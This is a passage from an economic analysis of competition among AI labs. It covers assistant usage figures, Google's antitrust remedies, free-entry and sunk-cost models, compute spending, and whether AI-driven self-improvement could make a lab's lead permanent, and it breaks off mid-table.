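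Google can nevertheless afford to wait for its money. Its parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion between July and September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says the plan for AI in search is to build the experience first, "followed by monetization". Microsoft could take the same approach with Internet Explorer because it made money from Windows.

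Evans thinks what followed the browser war matters more than the war itself, because the company that wins the chatbot market may also find that the profits are elsewhere. In February 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had no consumer strategy and that almost no consumers had heard of it. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue, largely by selling coding agents to businesses, which is close to the outcome he had in mind.

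### Who uses which assistant

The companies publish figures that look comparable but count different things.

| Assistant | Users | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | November 2026 | People who use it in a week |
| Gemini | over 1 billion | October 2026 | People who use the Gemini app in a month |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | May 2025 | People who use it in a month, mostly inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger |
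| Copilot | 150 million | October 2025 | People who use any of Microsoft's own Copilot products in a month, at home or at work |

A monthly count flatters a product that people use occasionally. Suppose ten people use an assistant during a month, six of them every week and four of them only once. The monthly figure is ten, but the average weekly figure is seven. ChatGPT's lead over Gemini is therefore larger than the table suggests. (There is a monthly figure for ChatGPT too. The research firm Sensor Tower counted a billion monthly users of the mobile app in June, in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), but that leaves out people who use only the website.)

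Meta's number is the hardest to interpret. WhatsApp and Instagram show the assistant to people who opened the app to do something else, and someone who asks it one question a month counts the same as someone who uses it every day. The figures for Meta AI and Copilot are also more than a year old.

ChatGPT's market share has fallen sharply while Gemini's has grown. Fortune (2026) reported data from Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps, showing that ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent. Comscore, which measures online audiences, counted the prompts that Americans typed into seven assistants. Between January and June 2026, ChatGPT's share of those prompts fell from 70 to 50 percent and Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent. Comscore did not publish the size of its panel or a margin of error.

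Google's distribution can't explain all of ChatGPT's loss. In Apptopia's data, Gemini gained 10.5 points while ChatGPT lost 23.8, so more than half of the loss went to other assistants, including Grok. In Comscore's data, Gemini's gain equals about two thirds of ChatGPT's loss.

Like Navigator in 1997, ChatGPT gained users while it lost share. Its user growth has sped up since those measurements. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI, said in November that ChatGPT had added 200 million weekly users in two months. Gemini added about 50 million monthly users between July and October. Netscape had no such recovery, but two months of faster growth are too few to show that ChatGPT's decline in share has ended.

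Fry also said that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many "search-like" queries as Google. He counts a query as a search when ChatGPT looks on the web for the answer. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison. If the figure is roughly right, ChatGPT has passed Bing within a couple of years without being built into every Windows computer, as Bing is.

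Google has not visibly suffered from chatbots. Pichai told investors in October that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Search revenue rose 17 percent in the second quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and 12 percent in the third. Google has put AI answers directly into its results, so many people may get what they want from a chatbot without opening one.

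### Distribution with and without a good product

Google owned Android and the leading search engine throughout this period, but its assistant, Gemini, did poorly at first. The app had only 90 million monthly users in October 2024, according to court documents quoted in 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025). There were about three billion Android devices, so this was at most a few percent of the people Google could easily have reached. Five months later the app had 350 million monthly users, and by the autumn of 2025 it had 650 million.

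Google's models had improved, and its new tool for making and editing images, Nano Banana, brought in 23 million people by itself. Google had also started paying Samsung in January 2025 to install Gemini on its phones, a Google executive testified in court. Nobody has separated the effect of the better products from that of the Samsung deal, but Google's older advantages had not been enough on their own.

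Microsoft's experience is more puzzling, because it had both distribution and a strong model. It put Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's models, into Windows and Office. Yet Vivek (2026) reports in *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* that fewer than 4.5 percent of commercial Microsoft 365 customers pay for Copilot, and far fewer use it every week. Microsoft reported about 450 million paid commercial seats at the start of the year, so if the percentage refers to seats, about 20 million people have the paid version.

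The product seems to have been at fault. According to Parekh's summary of an account by The Information, customers complained in the summer of 2025 that Copilot was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models as well. "At the time, that was heresy," he said. Copilot now sends some tasks to OpenAI's models and others to Anthropic's or Microsoft's own.

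Microsoft has since given up much of its consumer effort. In August 2026 it began merging its consumer and business apps and dropped several consumer features, including group chat and an animated character called Mico (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps*). *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026) calls the new version a strategic reset. Microsoft may yet do better with companies, where it already manages the files and accounts that an agent needs. The number of Copilot customers who pay by usage grew by more than 75 percent between July and September (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*), although Microsoft didn't give the starting number.

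Apple's control of the phone could not make up for its lack of a frontier model. It has around 2.5 billion devices in use and complete control over which assistant answers when someone presses the button. In June 2024 it announced a version of Siri that would understand a user's messages, calendar and apps. In March 2025 it postponed the release because the software wasn't reliable enough.

Meta is a partial exception to this pattern. Developers considered its Llama 4 models a fiasco, as Evans notes, but its user numbers held up. People who ask an assistant an occasional question inside WhatsApp may not notice or care that a better model exists. That kind of use is easy to win through distribution, but it is probably worth much less than a subscription.

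### Google's contracts after the 2025 ruling

Google's power over distribution depends partly on contracts, which a court now supervises. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta in Washington found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying to be the default on phones and in browsers. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022. The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome and stop the payments.

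Mehta refused both requests in September 2025, and generative AI was a large part of his reasoning. He wrote that it had changed the course of the case, and that companies such as OpenAI had more money and better technology to challenge Google than any traditional search company had in decades. He therefore saw less need for drastic measures. He also feared that banning payments would hurt Apple, Mozilla and others that depend on them.

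The ruling nevertheless covers AI products, because Mehta wanted to prevent Google from extending its dominance in search to assistants. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome or the Gemini app. It can't make a phone manufacturer take Gemini in order to get the Play Store. It must share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. In December 2025 Mehta limited default agreements, including those for AI apps, to one year. The restrictions run for six years.

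Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. The government, which had wanted stronger remedies, appealed the next month.

A rival can now bid for a default every year, but it still needs the money to win. Google's search business brings in about $250 billion a year at its current rate, so a $20 billion payment would be about 8 percent of that revenue, compared with 40 percent of OpenAI's. The ruling is likely to help rivals most where a manufacturer wants to offer several assistants, because Google can no longer pay it not to. The restrictions also came while ChatGPT was still ahead, which is early compared with the browser war.

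Under its AI agreement with Google, Apple is buying technology rather than making a Google product the default on its devices. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's own models, including those for the new Siri, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The software runs on Apple's devices and on servers under Apple's privacy rules, and it carries Apple's name. Apple kept its existing link from Siri to ChatGPT. The companies did not disclose a price, but Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

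Google gets revenue from supplying the model for Siri, and keeps OpenAI from supplying it, but it doesn't get the users. Someone who talks to Siri isn't using the Gemini app, and Apple could switch to another supplier or to its own model without asking its customers to do anything. If the reported price is right, Apple is paying about a twentieth as much for a frontier model as Google paid in 2022 to be the default search engine on Apple's devices.

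## Whether the cost of the frontier fixes the number of competitors

A market can be closed to newcomers even when every customer is free to switch suppliers. A town with enough filmgoers for one cinema will usually have only one, because a second would lose money even if it were more comfortable. Frontier AI may work the same way, because a developer has to pay for research and training before it sells anything, and perhaps only a few can earn that money back.

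### How many firms a market can support

Economists calculate the limit with a model of free entry, in which firms join a market for as long as they can cover their costs. Suppose that the price falls in a straight line as total sales rise, so that

price = a − b × total sales

and that each unit costs c to supply. There are N identical firms, and each sells the quantity q that earns it the most, given what the others sell. That quantity satisfies a − c − b × (others' sales) = 2bq. The others sell (N − 1)q between them, so q = (a − c)/(b(N + 1)), and the price exceeds cost by (a − c)/(N + 1). Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before fixed costs:

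profit = V/(N + 1)², where V = (a − c)²/b

V measures the size of the market. (A monopolist would earn a quarter of it.) Each firm also pays a fixed cost, F, which for an AI developer is mainly research and training. Firms can cover it only if V/(N + 1)² is at least F, which rearranges to

N + 1 ≤ √(V/F)

If V is 1,600 and F is 100, the square root of V/F is 4, so the market supports three firms. Each earns 100, which just covers F, and a fourth firm would reduce everyone's earnings to 64. If F rises to 400, the square root is 2 and only one firm can survive. But if V also quadruples, to 6,400, the market supports three firms again. Rising training costs therefore don't reduce the number of developers unless they rise faster than the market.

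The number of firms that can survive also depends on how hard they compete. In Bertrand competition between two firms with identical products, price falls to the cost of supply, so neither would earn anything towards the fixed cost F and only one could last. Buyers who switch at the slightest price cut may therefore end up with fewer suppliers.

A firm with another business can stay in the market even when the formula implies that it should leave. Suppose that V is 1,600 and F is 400, and that a good model also adds 300 to Google's profits from search. With one rival in the market, each firm earns about 178 from selling its model. Google's total of about 478 exceeds F, while the rival loses about 222 and has to leave.

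### When a bigger market costs more to enter

The model treats F as given, like the price of a cinema building. The economist John Sutton pointed out in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that firms often choose F themselves, by spending on research or advertising to make buyers prefer their product. He called this an endogenous sunk cost. It is endogenous because competition determines its size, and sunk because a firm that leaves the market can't get the money back.

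Suppose a better model would win a developer another tenth of the market. That tenth is worth $100 million a year if the whole market yields $1 billion a year in profit, and $10 billion a year if it yields $100 billion. Developers in the larger market will therefore spend far more on the better model. If they all do, none gains share, but a newcomer has to spend as much as they do.

The effect on the number of firms can be very large. In the table, F either stays at 100 or grows with the market, always equal to a sixteenth of V.

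| V | Firms if F stays at 100 | Firms if F is V/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 3 | 3 |
| 6,400 | 7 | 3 |
| 160,000 | 39 | 3 |

Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger countries tended to have less concentrated markets in industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar. But in heavily advertised industries, such as soft drinks, a few firms kept large shares even in the biggest countries.

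In later work, he added that research spending keeps a market concentrated only if improving one product draws buyers away from others. If buyers' needs differ enough, many firms can each lead a niche. AI could fit either case. Different developers lead in different uses, but each new general model tends to be better at many tasks, so a lab that spends more can threaten specialists in many niches at once.

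The labs' spending so far fits Sutton's account. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing capacity and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Our latest work*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. Some of this spending doesn't belong in F, because the cost of running models for customers rises with sales.

Anthropic's revenue has lately grown even faster. Parekh calculates from the company's stock-market prospectus that it spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. The market would have room for more developers if they could expect the same ratio, but Anthropic is the most successful seller, so its results are a poor guide to what a newcomer would earn.

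### Chipmaking and airliners

Evans thinks AI may come to resemble the computer chip or large airliner industry. Neither industry has network effects, but each generation of the product is harder and more expensive to develop than the last. Both began with dozens of companies at the cutting edge. Two now remain in large airliners, Boeing and Airbus, and one in the most advanced chips, TSMC.

Moore's law holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Evans compares AI to chipmaking using the less familiar Rock's law, which holds that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles every four years, or increases about a thousandfold over forty years. Each transistor became cheaper while the factory became too expensive for nearly everyone. AI could follow the same path, with answers becoming cheaper while only a handful of companies can afford to build the models.

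In February 2026, Evans guessed that a place among the frontier developers would probably cost a couple of hundred billion dollars a year in infrastructure. He doubted that it would bring much power over the products built on top. His main example is TSMC. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, he notes that TSMC's profit last year was $53 billion, less than half of Apple's, although Apple depends on its chips. Mobile networks did worse. Their traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude in 20 years and their revenue has reached a trillion dollars a year, but their share prices have stayed flat.

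Narayanan and Kapur are more positive about TSMC. In their history of six infrastructure industries, builders generally end up with thin margins, with chipmaking and cloud computing as the two partial exceptions. TSMC avoided thin margins by becoming a near-monopoly. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can earn excellent margins on a small part of the total. But a group of several AI developers might not earn even that. Evans points out that some of them will use their models mainly to support other businesses, so they may be content to sell model output at cost.

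The comparison with chipmaking has weaknesses. AI is easier to copy than a chip factory, because anyone can download an open-weight model and research ideas pass between labs within months. AI costs are also growing much faster. Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory rises about 19 percent a year, while Epoch AI finds that compute spending is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Three more years of quadrupling would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to more than $2.5 trillion, so this growth has to slow soon. Chipmakers dropped out over decades, but AI spending may level off before most developers have to drop out.

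### Commitments and spending

Reports about the cost of AI often put very different sums side by side.

| Company | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | nearly $10 billion | Spent on compute and infrastructure, July–September 2026 |
| Anthropic | $900.9 billion | Promised purchases and leases, up to 2045 |
| OpenAI | $730.4 billion | Signed contracts for compute |
| OpenAI | $856 billion | Compute spending it projected in July 2026 |
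| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | over $515 billion | Capital spending, January–September 2026 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | Capital spending they expect for all of 2026 |

Most of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments falls due years from now. EconoTimes reports that about $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, the payments up to 2030 average roughly $117 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current run rate. As of June, Anthropic had promised to buy $475 billion of computing capacity. The $900.9 billion total is far higher partly because it includes later deals and leases that have not begun.

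OpenAI has published no such filing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), based on a small tracker of signed contracts, puts OpenAI's commitments at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. It puts Anthropic's at $671.5 billion, so by the same measure OpenAI has promised slightly more.

OpenAI's plans for compute spending keep changing. It spoke of $1.4 trillion in commitments, then gave investors a target of about $600 billion in February. By July its projection had risen to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gives a lower July figure of $750 billion, for spending by 2030.

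The cloud companies' figures are mostly money already spent on buildings and equipment. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their quarterly accounts and thinks they are likely to spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. Not all of this spending is for AI. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent between July and September, about $51 billion went to its cloud business. Adding these figures to the labs' commitments would also count some spending twice, because when Anthropic commits to renting Google's chips and Google buys those chips, both totals include them.

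The expense is straining even these companies' finances. Over the past year, the cash the four had left after capital spending fell by 70 percent, to a combined $62 billion, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

Non-cancellable contracts can also deter new competitors. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, including deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft under which it pays a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can still leave if the supplier seriously breaks the agreement. A lab in this position would rather sell its capacity cheaply than leave it idle. A newcomer that has signed nothing can foresee a price war and stay out.

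The same contracts could ruin the lab that signed them. As Kahn stresses, its customers have made few promises in return.

### Suppliers who are also rivals

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Few start-ups could pay that, but they can rent computing capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier this way, without an older business to fund them, but renting has left them dependent on companies that compete with them.

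Google, Amazon and Microsoft each rent computing capacity to Anthropic, own part of it, buy its models and sell AI products of their own. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its plans from its orders (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, xAI.

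These suppliers have good reasons not to cut Anthropic off. Google earns rent from Anthropic and gains as a shareholder when it does well, and the contracts bind both sides. A more likely harm is that Anthropic gets fewer new chips than it wants. If Google has 100,000 new chips and demand for twice as many, it decides whether Gemini or an outside lab gets the ones that no contract covers.

Anthropic is trying to reduce the risk in two ways. It spent years building software that can move work between four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also begun to lease data centres through partners other than its main cloud suppliers, under a plan called Anthropic Direct, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Both measures make it harder for any one supplier to squeeze Anthropic, and both add to the cost that a newcomer would have to match.

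Investors have so far been willing to pay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, and SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Capital on this scale is available to developers that investors already regard as leaders, but that does not mean a new competitor could raise as much.

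### Who has entered anyway

DeepSeek is the best-known case of cheap entry. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares the $5.4 million cost of training its V3 model with $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The two companies paid about the same for each calculation, but DeepSeek's design needed less than a hundredth as many. The $5.4 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek also had to pay for staff, earlier experiments and chips, so entry cost it much more.

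It nevertheless had a large effect on prices. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged 55 cents per million input tokens for its R1 reasoning model, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief*, prices for reasoning models then fell sharply, and OpenAI cut its flagship's price by 80 percent. Du estimates that DeepSeek's market share rose from zero to 13 percent in 18 months, while OpenAI's fell from 65 to 34 percent over three years.

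Du's concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in the same three years, equivalent to a change from about two equal-sized firms to about five. Du calls the latest figure moderate, but it is above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

xAI and Meta entered by a more expensive route. xAI began in 2023 and within about two years had a model that led OpenRouter's usage rankings. Meta fell behind in 2025, rebuilt its AI group and returned with Muse Wonder in October 2026. Evans remarks that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk "jumped from zero back onto the leaderboards" within six months, which would have been impossible in the market for PC operating systems in 1999.

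Both men's success is evidence that no network effect protects the frontier, but it doesn't show that entry is cheap, because both could draw on enormous wealth. Money alone isn't enough, since Apple, Amazon and Microsoft had plenty of it and, in Evans's view, had still not reached the frontier by early 2026. SpaceX's deals with Anthropic also suggest that some entrants may not stay, since a company that rents a large amount of capacity to a competitor may have concluded that its chips earn more that way than by running its own models.

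### Yesterday's frontier and today's

Mozilla estimates that open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four months. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind.

Existing AI abilities also get cheaper very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, so work that costs a dollar today would cost about 8 cents next year. Some costs have fallen much faster. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) ranged from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the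 test and the level of performance, so 13-fold is a rough average.

This estimate concerns the cost of using a model, not of training one, and it applies to a fixed level of ability, whereas the best level available keeps rising. Du finds that the prices of cheap models halved about every 13 months, though with a lot of scatter, and that flagship prices did not fall steadily. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic cut the price of its largest model, Opus, by two thirds, to $5 per million input tokens. A few months later it announced a stronger model, Mythos, at $25.

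Training probably follows a similar pattern. Suppose that the leaders spent $1 billion on last year's best model and $4 billion on this year's, and that better methods cut the cost of reaching any given level of ability by three-quarters each year. A newcomer could now match last year's model for $250 million, a quarter of what the leaders spent on it, but would need $4 billion to match this year's best model, four times what it took to match the best model a year ago.

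How much this protects the leaders depends on how much buyers will pay for the latest four months of progress. By Zhang and colleagues' estimates, a model four months behind an otherwise identical rival would win about 39 percent as much business at the same price. That is a serious handicap, but it still leaves the trailing developer some business, and a company that charges a tenth of the price can win simple work that doesn't need the best model.

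### Whether scarce compute protects profits

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip industry, thinks the labs will keep their high margins. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38 percent to more than 70 percent within months. It argues that rivals won't compete this away because open-weight models remain noticeably worse at real office work, regardless of their benchmark scores, and because no lab has enough compute to serve the whole market.

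The second reason is limited capacity, since the Bertrand argument assumes that each lab can serve the whole market. Suppose that two labs can each serve 40 of 100 customers, that each customer costs $2 to serve, and that every customer would pay at least $5. Both labs can charge $5, because a lab that is already full gains nothing by cutting its price. If each could serve all 100, competition would push the price down to $2.

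Narayanan and Kapur expect new data centres and more efficient software to end the shortage. They compare the shortage with the early American railways, which returned an estimated 15 percent a year up to 1860. Capacity then caught up with demand, and many railway companies went bankrupt. Evans also calls the shortage temporary, and attributes the crunch of early 2026 to a single use, software development.

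The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long the shortage will last. It had not ended by October 2026, when Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, plausibly faster than supply. But its range for current demand, 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, is too wide to predict with much confidence when supply will catch up.

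Supply can also grow without new chips. Nishball and colleagues report that better software raised the output of the same Nvidia chip from 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000 when running one DeepSeek model. They treat this as a source of profit for the labs, which it is as long as demand absorbs the extra tokens. But it also supports Narayanan and Kapur's case, because a few more such improvements could turn a shortage into a surplus in less time than it takes to build a power station.

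A long compute shortage would hurt newcomers. Dwarkesh argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that if AI becomes very good at valuable work, the labs that earn the most from each chip will outbid everyone else for chips, and a company with no revenue will struggle to catch up. Expensive compute would also shrink the relative price gap between the best model and a weaker one. If each model costs $1 to run, and the developers add $3 for the better model and $1 for the other, the better one costs twice as much, at $4 against $2. If the cost of compute rises to $10, the prices become $13 and $11, and the better model costs only 18 percent more.

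A surplus would reduce profits and might still reduce the number of established labs. If prices halved and Anthropic's sales volume stayed the same, its revenue would fall to about $40 billion a year while $70.7 billion of commitments came due. The payments rise after the first year, so the money from its share sale would cover the difference for less than two years. Google could cover a similar loss with income from search for much longer. A newcomer with no commitments could then rent idle chips cheaply, as internet companies used spare fibre-optic cable after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s.

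## Whether AI that improves AI would make a lead permanent

Every form of lock-in in the PC market worked through customers and the companies that supplied them. Windows was hard to displace because so many people and programs depended on it, but owning Windows did not make Microsoft much better at writing the next version. An AI lab's best model can write code, run experiments and help design its own successor, so a lab that is ahead might improve faster than its rivals, and its lead would grow rather than shrink. In the full version of this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, which then do the next round of research.

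A lead of this kind could last without lock-in. If the leader pulls further ahead every year, no newcomer can offer the extra quality that the switching condition requires, so the leader keeps its customers even if they could leave freely.

### When a gap grows and when it closes

Suppose the leading lab scores 20 on some scale of capability and a follower scores 10. Each year, both gain 10 points from their staff and computers, plus h points for every point they already have, because a better model helps more with research. The follower also learns from the leader by reading published research, hiring the leader's staff and studying its products, which closes a fraction d of the gap each year.

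leader's gain = 10 + h × leader's score

follower's gain = 10 + h × follower's score + d × gap

Subtracting one from the other gives

next year's gap = this year's gap × (1 + h − d)

If h is 0.3 and d is 0.5, the leader gains 16 points and rises from 20 to 36. The follower gains 13 points from its own work and 5 from the leader, rising from 10 to 28. The gap falls from 10 points to 8. If d is 0.1 instead, the follower gains only 1 point from the leader and reaches 24, so the gap grows to 12.

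| Help from own models (h) | Leak from the leader (d) | Gap after one year | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 12 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 11 | 16 |

Even a small gap grows whenever h is larger than d. But a lab that gets a great deal of help from its own models can still lose its lead if its methods leak quickly.

A gap can also widen in points without widening in months. In the second row, the follower starts about nine months behind the leader. After a year it is at 24, a level the leader passed about nine months before. Customers comparing today's models would notice the gap in points, but a lab that fears a rival will fully automate research first would look at the gap in months.

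In their study of OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues estimated that a developer loses 39 to 50 percent of a technical lead in a year, so d has exceeded h by roughly 0.4 to 0.5. For leads to start growing, h would have to rise by that much while d stayed the same. The data begin in early 2024, so most of them predate any large contribution from AI to research.

The leader can partly control how much its AI helps competitors. Once it releases a model, researchers at other labs can use it too, unless the terms of use prevent them. A lab can avoid this by keeping its best model to itself, but it gives up sales, which is costly when customers spend most of their money on the newest models.

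Computing power also limits how much a better model helps, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a lab's AI models double its research labour and its compute stays the same, it progresses 46 percent faster. If a rival doubles its compute instead, it progresses 37 percent faster, so a rich company such as Google could offset much of the advantage by buying chips. The gains could also stop compounding if ideas get harder to find. When the next round of improvements is more than 46 percent harder to find, progress slows even though research labour has doubled.

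### Anthropic's plan to "close the loop"

In its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market flotation, Anthropic told investors that it intends to use AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan in the prospectus as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. "Core" is his judgement, and companies have legal reasons to warn investors of every way they might fail. But a company would have less reason to fear losing without self-improvement if it believed rivals would quickly copy the gains.

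Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

Within two weeks, Anthropic changed its account of its own progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and added that it might "imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold.

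The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years did before. Automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. It did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model at the time, had met the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

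### How much AI speeds up research

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the staff who worked on the assessment think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. With much less confidence, they attribute perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

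In May 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In the model's terms, Anthropic thinks the leak is large enough to be worth reducing.

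Tadepalli disputes the share that METR credits to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to give them more compute, and he calculates that AI's share falls below half once he accounts for this. This matters to rivals, who can buy more compute but not a model that Anthropic hasn't released.

A more awkward objection appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread whose pseudonymous writer commented on METR's findings in November 2026. The objection is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of progress on this index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI took the lead. Anthropic's rate also doubled, but only in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up.

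On this account, each lab sped up once, at a different time. Anthropic may have sped up simply because it got the benefit of reasoning models a year late. That would explain why METR's estimate falls when it includes other labs, since part of what looks new at Anthropic had already happened at OpenAI. METR's view deserves weight because it had access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It accepts that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. But if nostalgebraist is right, the same facts are evidence of diffusion, because a technique that gave one lab the lead later gave its rival the same boost.

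Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI that improves AI could keep accelerating progress on a fixed amount of compute. A more capable model does more research, which produces a still more capable model, but progress keeps speeding up only if each round adds more than the last. He thinks the recent evidence moderately favours such acceleration. Even if he is right, every lab might go through the same acceleration a few months apart.

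### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures that labs normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, which it learns to do in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The paper gave the loss as log-perplexity, where a lower score is better.

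GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model scored 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). In METR's analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They excluded the unreleased model from this calculation.

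OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68. A lab at 0.732 would need about a year and a half to reach 0.70 at the old rate, but only two and a half months at the new one. Pachocki thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

The jump could still have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had saved up and then used computing power it already had. The jump would then be a one-time gain that required no help from AI.

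There are also doubts about the measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training made the models far more capable. The reverse may now be true. METR found that two broader indices of capability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output to improve an answer.

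The record compares OpenAI only with its own past. On 4 December, Kaplan published a loss curve for Anthropic's models as well. Loss depends on the text sample and on how a model divides text into tokens, so the two curves can't show which lab is ahead.

### How long leads have lasted

No single figure measures the length of a lead, because labs can be ahead in several ways.

| What trails what | Typical delay |
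|---|---|
| Anthropic's new frontier versions, behind a rival's release | about a week |
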